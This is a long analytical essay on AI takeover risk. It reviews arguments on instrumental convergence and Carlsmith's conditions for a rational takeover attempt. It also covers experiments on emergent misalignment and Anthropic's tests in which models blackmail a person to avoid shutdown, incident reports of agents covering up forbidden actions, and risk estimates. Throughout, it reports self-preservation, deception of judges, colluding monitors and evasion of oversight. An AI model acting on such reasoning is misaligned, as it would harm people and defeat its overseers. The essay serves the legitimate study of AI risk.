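Gallow calls these tendencies "biases" in a weak sense. If Sia has N choices, she is biased toward one of them if her probability of making it is greater than 1/N. With 100 choices, a probability of 1.1 percent would be a bias. When a reader suggested that a preference for predictability would give Sia a reason to eliminate other agents, Gallow answered that even if it did, we should still think it very unlikely that she would try.

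A small bias toward each option can still add up, however. Suppose Sia has 100 plans, each with about a 1 percent chance of being chosen, and 90 of them start with acquiring more computers. There is then about a 90 percent chance that she will start by acquiring computers. Whether real choices look like this depends on how many plans share the same early steps, and that number does not follow from the assumption that desires are random.

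Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent always maximizes expected value by its own standards. He assumes that its goals are equally likely to favor any outcome, that no goals are impossible, and that it is not indifferent to everything. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

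He proves that if one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the better position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern. An AI that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which produces whatever would have happened if someone had destroyed it, but it can also do other things.

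Real choices are seldom so simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent, leaving each of the rest at about 8 percent. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while one that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Their expected values are as follows.

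| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so an observer who does not know which one is choosing cannot predict the choice. But almost any agent would be tempted by a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are already excellent or who would lose a great deal by trying. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much power, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they do.

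He also concedes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, each can get any topping just by suggesting it, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and none will give way. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be close to random, but he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be worrying.

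### How much power an AI would want

Even if power would help most AIs achieve their goals, it does not follow that they would try to rule the world. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a claim much stronger than either, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": many agents will probably seek so much power that their success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

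Informally, Thorstad notes that an AI might be misaligned only in valuing green tea a little too highly. The argument needs an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that cares about something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad doubts that training errors would be that large in systems that understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up its research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Like Barnett's evidence from GPT-4, this is better evidence of what a model understands than of what it would do if it could carry out the plan.

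Thorstad objects to the theorems on the grounds that most possible rearrangements of an AI's values may not be values it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. A person with the opposite values is possible, but he doubts that a slightly different upbringing would have made him that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of bad arrangements, but it doesn't make him more likely to have one. Goertzel similarly points out that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Thorstad's objection leaves open how reliably training excludes bad goals, a question that requires evidence about training.

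Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take instrumental convergence seriously but make a related concession. States seek power, but they do not generally destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI with even a modest concern for people might similarly stop short of destroying them. Someone who accepts this can still worry about AIs that have no such concern, or too little to restrain them when they could gain a great deal.

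### When an attempt would make sense to the AI

Carlsmith has tried to replace the general claim about convergence with a list of conditions under which an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. He did this first in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and then in a 2025 essay.

Some conditions concern the AI's agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and its behavior must result from this planning. A language model might be able to plan but still produce most of its text in some other way. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Finally, it must consider taking over as one of its possible plans, which people pursuing everyday goals usually don't do.

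The AI must also care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs a month. Carlsmith expects developers to meet most of these conditions on purpose, because they want AIs that can run experiments or companies. He is less sure about the time span, because many valuable tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the entire future. But a client might ask an AI to help a company grow for five years, and an AI trained to avoid harm might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now without anyone intending it.

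Even an AI that meets all these conditions has to prefer an attempt at takeover to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks that discussions of convergence have often neglected this part. Treating the AI as a maximizer of expected value, one can write his comparison as

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is the chance of success, S is the value of success to the AI, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best peaceful option. S takes account of anything the AI dislikes doing along the way, such as lying or killing.

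Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live on the run. Suppose she rates success at 100, getting caught at 0 and keeping her job at 60. She needs a 60 percent chance of success to justify the theft, so she doesn't steal the money. If a dislike of stealing lowers the value of success to 80, she needs 75 percent. If her job then becomes miserable and its value falls to 30, she needs only 37.5 percent, so she steals the money.

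Developers can work on each term. They can use better security and monitoring to make an attempt less likely to succeed, give the AI a strong aversion to deception, or make cooperation more attractive to it. Carlsmith thinks people already restrain one another with a similar mixture, by making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

The classic argument skips most of this because it assumes an AI that can take over easily and in many different ways. If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter to the AI's decision. Its scruples hardly matter either if it has so many options that it can find one they don't rule out. An AI that has learned not to lie, for example, might find a way of misleading people that its own concept of lying doesn't cover. Under these assumptions, even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to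 lead the AI to take over.

One of Bostrom's examples depends heavily on this assumption. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that the paperclip exists if it stays put, and would be 99.999 percent sure after a successful takeover, but would lose the paperclip if the takeover failed. Attempting a takeover makes sense only if the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes a similar point about a 1 percent chance of failure, which would be more than enough to deter this AI.

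Carlsmith adds that an AI might not want to take over even if it easily could. Someone who would accept a peaceful kingdom may not want one they have to bomb flat to win. An AI may also have several goals, and not taking over may serve some of them better. Defenders of the classic argument can answer by assuming an AI powerful enough to take over without damaging anything it values, but each answer of this kind makes the argument apply to a more extreme AI.

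### Whether the AI could win

The premise therefore depends heavily on the AI's ability to take control. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological or other lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether the first superintelligence would have one depends partly on how suddenly it arrived.

If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks, its developers might have little time to improve their defenses, and rivals might have nothing comparable. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that such an AI would have a decisive advantage. But he points out that, even with fairly rapid progress, it would enter a world different from today's, with many slightly weaker AIs already in it. Some of these would have been strengthening computer security, testing the systems that monitor new models, or watching the new AI at work.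 Competing developers would have strong AIs of their own. It is also unclear how much one superintelligence could achieve against very large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that were only somewhat better than humans.

Gradual progress makes a takeover by one AI harder, but it does not protect people from AIs in general. Developers who rely on some AIs to restrain others have to be able to trust the ones they rely on. An AI that monitors another could approve behavior it recognizes as dangerous, because the two might share a goal or make a deal that serves both. AIs could also stop obeying people without any agreement between them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding a single AI that could easily take over. He thinks it will be much harder to avoid a situation in which humanity would lose control if enough AIs sought power and the restrictions on them failed.

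Having many AIs provides less protection against a takeover if they tend to go wrong together. Suppose a takeover requires two AIs to cooperate, and each has a 10 percent chance of being willing. The chance that both are willing is 1 percent if their goals are independent, but it could be as high as 10 percent if the same training flaw would affect both. Copies of one model are the clearest case of shared flaws, but models from different companies may also have similar flaws if the companies use similar training methods. Copies might still fail to cooperate if each wanted power for itself.

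### The alternative of trade and law

Matthew Barnett thinks gradual progress undermines the argument more deeply. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, he accepts that AIs may become much more capable than people and may not share human values, but claims they would usually do better by working within the law. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy an enormous number of them. War is wasteful and might fail, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist any AI that tried to seize control. If wars did break out, he expects mixed coalitions of humans and AIs on both sides.

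In terms of the inequality above, Barnett argues that B is high and that p × S is lower than people assume. This does not require the AI to be kind, since even a paperclip maximizer can benefit from buying paperclips. Barnett also thinks the opposing view would predict frequent violent attempts by humans to take over the world, because most people do not fully share one another's values, yet such attempts are rare.

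A commenter objected that an AI could do terrible harm without violence. It might persuade people to adopt an ideology that led them to starve for the sake of a growing robot economy. Or it might lobby to legalize heat pollution and then build so many factories on the ocean floor that the seas boiled. Barnett considered the commenter's first version of the second case violent and unlawful because it involved bribery. But he granted that his argument was not about people peacefully and lawfully handing over control. Such a handover could still count as an AI takeover if it went against human wishes.

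Another weakness of the objection from trade is that trade protects people only while they have something to bargain with. At first they would have a great deal, including factories, land, power stations and the authority to shut AIs down. But their labor would lose value as AIs became able to do the same work better and more cheaply. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day, but the land and energy that keep the person alive would produce 50 units a day if AIs used them. An AI that could take those resources without punishment would gain more by taking them than by hiring the person. Even if AIs obeyed the law in the early years, this could still happen, because an AI that planned to break the law later would also have reason to obey it while it was weak.

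People might still live on what they owned, as many retired people do now. Rich societies do not generally confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day and want the rules to last. AIs might support property rights for a similar reason, since newer models would eventually make them obsolete too. That would protect people if AIs could not change the rules for humans without putting their own property at risk. But if AIs could agree to take property only from humans, and enforce that limit among themselves, their interest in stable laws would give people little protection. People's safety would then depend on whether the AIs cared about them, or on whether restrictions on the AIs still worked.

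## How likely the outcome is, judged by trained models and by estimates

Early arguments for the default claim often involved a programmer who writes down a goal and leaves something out. Developers of modern AI mostly train a neural network until it behaves in ways that score well, rather than writing down goals for it, and any goals it has are a by-product of the training. The first premise of the standard argument then becomes a claim about what training produces, which researchers can partly test on existing models.

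### Goals that come from training

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the training-based argument for general readers in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that developers build powerful AI by trial and error. The AI tries something, a person or a program rates the result, and the training process adjusts the network so that highly rated behavior becomes more common. The resulting AI is good at its task, but nobody really knows how or why.

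Suppose a developer trains an AI to answer questions, and the human judge who rates the answers is wrong about 5 questions in every 100. An AI that always answers honestly gets 95 good ratings. An AI that works out what the judge believes and answers accordingly gets 100, so training favors it over the honest AI the developer wanted. Karnofsky considers adding a panel to check some of the answers, but argues that training would then favor whatever convinces the panel.

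AIs with many different goals could also earn good ratings. If an AI wanted power or paperclips and understood its situation, its best move during training would be to look safe and useful, as an AI that really wanted to help would. Punishing it for deception might teach it to stop deceiving people, or only to avoid getting caught. A developer who sees fewer accidents can't easily tell which has happened. Karnofsky therefore expects the warning signs to be ambiguous, and the same problem affects most of the experiments described below.

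His argument assumes that an AI will learn whatever rule scores best, even a complicated one, and that developers take no specific countermeasures. He finds it less convincing on the second premise, which concerns whether unintended goals would lead an AI to seek control.

Small systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, meant to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such failures can escape detection, but says no known example comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require. He also expects broad knowledge to make these failures rarer in language models.

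### The case for near-certainty

The strongest current statement of the standard argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using methods and knowledge anything like today's, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how events would unfold. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which doesn't require knowing where each molecule will go.

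They argue that engineers grow modern AIs rather than design them, so engineers understand the training process but not the resulting mind. Like the desires that evolution gave humans, an AI's preferences may produce good behavior during training and very different behavior once it has new options. A superintelligence would have far more new options than people have had, so the things it liked best would probably not involve humans. Developers would also have to succeed on the first real attempt, because they can practice only on AIs too weak to take over, and a failure with one strong enough to do so would leave nobody able to try again.

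This last step largely determines how much weight to give present evidence. All the experiments so far have used models that are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If gaining that capability changes an AI's situation completely, its good behavior beforehand is weak evidence of how it will behave afterward. But if AIs become more capable gradually and spend years in positions of increasing responsibility, the behavior of each generation is fairly good evidence of how the next will behave.

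The philosopher William MacAskill, in a 2025 review of the book, objected to the comparison with evolution. AI developers deliberately try to shape how a model will behave in environments it has never met, whereas evolution had no such aim for humans. Developers can also place a model in thousands of strange situations and change its training if they dislike the result. This is a good reason to expect them to do better than evolution did, but it doesn't help with a situation they can't stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to take over the world.

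Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputes a different step in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He objects that the classic argument relies on a general story about incentives as proof and tacitly assumes an AI with a single narrow goal. He thinks real models pick up many humanlike motivations and personalities from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among them. A model could still become dangerous, for instance by adopting what UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* calls a "pathological" persona. His main remedy is to train models on an identity and a central document of values. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution*, warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect its ideals.

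If Amodei is right, the range of likely goals is much narrower than the range of possible ones, and it centers on the goals of human characters. That weakens the argument from arbitrary goals, but it doesn't make an AI's goals safe, because human characters include tyrants and fanatics.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would probably trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over those of a median human, though he considers it a close call. He is still very worried about later models, which shows that someone can accept nearly all the good news about current models and keep a high estimate of the risk.

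### Bad training that spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave worse in general. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In one experiment from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, on risky financial data. The share of its answers on a general test that counted as misaligned rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

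The researchers then tried to undo the damage by adding a pattern of internal activity to the damaged model as it wrote. They had already found that this pattern corresponded to honesty in the original model. Two versions of the method raised honesty to 79.4 and 74.6 percent, both higher than in the original model, so the bad training had not destroyed the model's internal distinction between honesty and dishonesty. The share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2 and 20.8 percent, so restoring honesty did not repair everything else.

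In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They did not find a strong example. The misaligned models gave much worse answers to some questions than to others, and the model's internal activity before the bad training helped predict which questions would get the worse answers. This fits the idea that the training shifts the model toward something it had already learned.

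These results bear on the first premise because they show that a developer can train one behavior and get another, in large language models as well as in toy agents. Thorstad's expectation that broad knowledge will keep such errors narrow therefore needs qualifying. But the researchers deliberately used bad training data, and the models gave bad answers to questions without making long-term plans to gain power. If character traits tend to come in bundles, the effects of good training might also spread further than a developer planned.

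In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how the model should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen earlier. Karnofsky's point that the same behavior fits several goals is thus true of real models. But the researchers could also use the documents to influence which values a model adopted, and they substantially reduced harmful behavior this way.

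### Erratic failures and purposeful ones

An AI that makes random mistakes can cause serious accidents, but it is not going to carry out a long plan to take over the world. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. The study defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

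The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among answers to the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

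Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were more incoherent, although this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

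This is evidence against the second premise, with some limits. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. A model with a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 20 percent. A better model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 75 percent, even though both its bias and its variance are lower. A high score therefore does not mean that a model is too erratic to carry out a plan.

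The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched them reasonably well. So the study mostly measured how models fail at what they were supposed to do, and didn't test how steadily a model pursues a bad goal it has been given. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number averaged. An AI usually can't take an irreversible action ten times and average the results, but it could compare ten plans before acting.

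Real incidents suggest that AI failures are not always erratic. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission and broken into an outside company's systems during a test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A cover-up requires some consistency of purpose, at least for the length of a task, but these incidents don't show that the models had a lasting wish for power.

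### Training a model to behave well

Anthropic's work on blackmail offers the most detailed evidence about whether developers can fix a bad tendency after finding it. In a test with a fictional scenario, a model working for a company learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person. Many models, including some in the Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed the person. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find the cause and remove it.

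They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, and concluded that it mostly had not. Safety training for Claude 4 consisted largely of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. It behaved worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude. This explanation is closer to Amodei's account of personas than to Karnofsky's account of an AI that learns to manipulate its judges.

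The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in situations very similar to the tests. On average across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more data.

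In a quite different set of examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which wasn't in danger and had no action to take, gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behavior rose to 19 percent. In other experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

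This is evidence against a strong form of the first premise. The researchers changed how a model behaved in situations unlike its training examples, and the benefit survived further training by trial and error. The result is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the tests cover a few fictional scenarios and most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

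In the less successful experiments, training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. The blackmail test alone would not have shown that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten known failures in models, including deception and flattery. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and trained models with them. Their best methods greatly reduced each failure, held up on tests the agents had not used, and worked on larger models. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents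 could work only on failures that were already known and measurable, and the most worrying part of Karnofsky's argument concerns failures that nobody detects.

After the work on blackmail, Anthropic researchers found new failures in other simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, since the advice examples were the best of many things that Kutasov and colleagues tried, but it suggests that their success is not yet typical.

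Lindsey also reports that it may be getting harder to check why models act as they do. Some newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. His team has therefore moved toward tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### Turning the argument into a probability

A forecaster has to combine evidence of this kind with judgments about politics, business and the speed of progress. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AIs that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

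| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
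| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The first premise was partly a forecast about technology, and events have made it look much more likely. Chen and colleagues' agents already plan and carry out research better than the experts they competed with. Setting the first premise to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged raises the overall estimate to about 8 percent, and setting the second to 100 percent as well raises it to about 10 percent. These corrections are rough because the premises are connected. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 percent, allowing for up to fifty years of work on safety. If powerful AIs arrive much sooner, that figure should perhaps be higher.

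The third premise is also the one the experiments affect most. Suppose the first two premises are certain and the last three keep the probabilities Carlsmith gave them. Someone impressed by the success of ethical training might lower the probability of the third to 20 percent, which gives an overall risk of about 5 percent. Someone who put more weight on Lindsey's remarks might raise it to 80 percent, for a risk of about 20 percent. The recent evidence doesn't clearly favor either figure.

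Carlsmith gave the fourth premise only 65 percent partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. He notes that people have limited dangerous technologies before, and that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. The incidents of 2026 look like the early warnings he had in mind. Whether they lower the risk depends on how developers and governments respond.

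Yudkowsky has criticized this way of estimating as the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People seldom give a single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to come out less likely. If someone gives every step 80 percent, an argument with six steps comes out at 26 percent, and the same argument divided into ten steps comes out at 11 percent.

Multiplying the estimates for a series of steps also gives the right answer only if each estimate allows for what the earlier steps would reveal if they came true. Suppose AIs are equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of three steps toward disaster has a 20 percent chance if they are easy to control and an 80 percent chance if they are hard. Each step considered separately has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5 percent. But the true chance of all three is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, or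 26 percent, because the first step would be a sign that AIs are hard to control and so should raise the estimates for the next two.

Carlsmith discusses these problems and tries a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also gives about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the numbers consistent with the longer version. He points out that using very few premises has the opposite danger of hiding how many things have to happen. When he used low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. The objection that his estimate understates the risk is therefore a reason to distrust the precise figure, but it doesn't provide a better one.

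### What surveys add

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for people who lead work on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

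The question did not mention AI, although several respondents did in their comments. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently, and one excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence. Most of them had already decided that these dangers deserved their time, which probably raises the estimates. Carlsmith admits something similar about himself and the friends he discusses the subject with.

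A broader but older survey, from 2023, reached 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It used four different questions about outcomes like human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. The survey predates the experiments described here, so the answers cannot reflect their results.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers about what worried people in the field. Extinction did not make the top ten, and only 3 percent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about something that is happening now. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates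 Apocalyptic Risks* object that a preoccupation with speculative dangers distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. This objection is mainly about priorities and does not settle how likely extinction is.

None of the people in these surveys has a record of predicting events of this kind, so their answers are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of how likely the outcome is.

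### What "default" can still mean

The strength of the default claim depends on what counts as ordinary work and what counts as the difficult task that an AI's makers have to get right. Karnofsky uses "default" for a world in which developers take no specific countermeasures. That world no longer exists, if it ever did. Claude 4 had already been through safety training when its makers caught it blackmailing people in tests.

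The evidence supports a modest version of the claim as Karnofsky means it. Models trained mainly to be capable do not reliably acquire the values their developers intended, and safety training for one setting may fail in another. The evidence doesn't show that the resulting values would usually be bad enough, or consistent enough, to lead to a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a much stronger version, in which the countermeasures developers now use would also fail. If the first two of Carlsmith's six premises are certain, the other four would have to average about 97 percent each to produce a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. No experiment on current models comes close to justifying figures that high. Anyone who holds them has to rely on the argument that a superintelligence would differ from current models in the ways that matter most, and that developers would get only one chance.

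## What an unfriendly AI future would contain and what it would be worth

In the paperclip story, everyone dies and the AI fills space with objects that nobody values. An AI could instead spare people and waste the rest of the universe, or kill everyone and then create a civilization of happy minds. Anyone who wants to use the unfriendly AI future as a baseline therefore needs a view on both whether people survive and what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

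### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares gives several reasons why an AI with no concern for people and enough power to do as it likes would not leave them alone. It could use the energy in plants and animals to begin expanding into space a little sooner. It would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching people closely enough to prevent that.

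In the comments on Soares's essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an economy of AIs and robots growing as fast as possible would kill people by ruining Earth's climate as a by-product. He finds this more plausible than death from the loss of sunlight.

People still keep horses, although cars have replaced them, because some people like horses. Soares accepts that an AI that liked people would keep them too, but he thinks developers don't know how to build such an AI.

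### The price of sparing people

A superintelligence would have to give up very little energy to keep people alive. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and still capture almost all of the light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

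The AI's larger loss from keeping people alive would probably be delay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it would slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Expansion through the reachable universe would take billions of years, so Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could reduce this loss further by moving people into shelters while it wrecked the rest of the planet, or by scanning their brains and running the scans on computers.

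Yudkowsky uses a calculation to show that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he would hardly miss it; he would have to want to. Similarly, an AI with no concern for people gains slightly by taking the last of the sunlight and loses nothing that it values.

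Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for their sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result economists call comparative advantage. In his example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and Sylvania needs 50. If each country does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation holds only if the Sylvanians keep their land, and Freedonia might gain more by seizing it than by trading.

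This is a good answer to people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone simply because space is large, but not to Greenblatt and Christiano, who think an AI might care about people slightly. If sparing Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, slight concern might be enough.

### Whether an AI would care a little

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. In his reply to Soares, Christiano observes that most societies would spend far more than that on minor goals, including treating fictional characters well. He sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would make complete indifference nearly certain.

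Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The AI might also care about something that only resembles humanity. People who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might replace it with a version it preferred. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. It could act that way for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to give people a share of the future.

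In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano said that this exaggerates how precise the AI's concern would have to be. He argued that someone who wants to help a weaker species and can talk to it will notice if its members consider the proposed help no better than death, and will try something else. Soares was not persuaded. He said that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if he could spend the $5 helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship, a change the fish might not have chosen.

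Current models pick up concern for people from human writing, which makes complete indifference less likely, but further training could distort that concern into a form that protects nobody.

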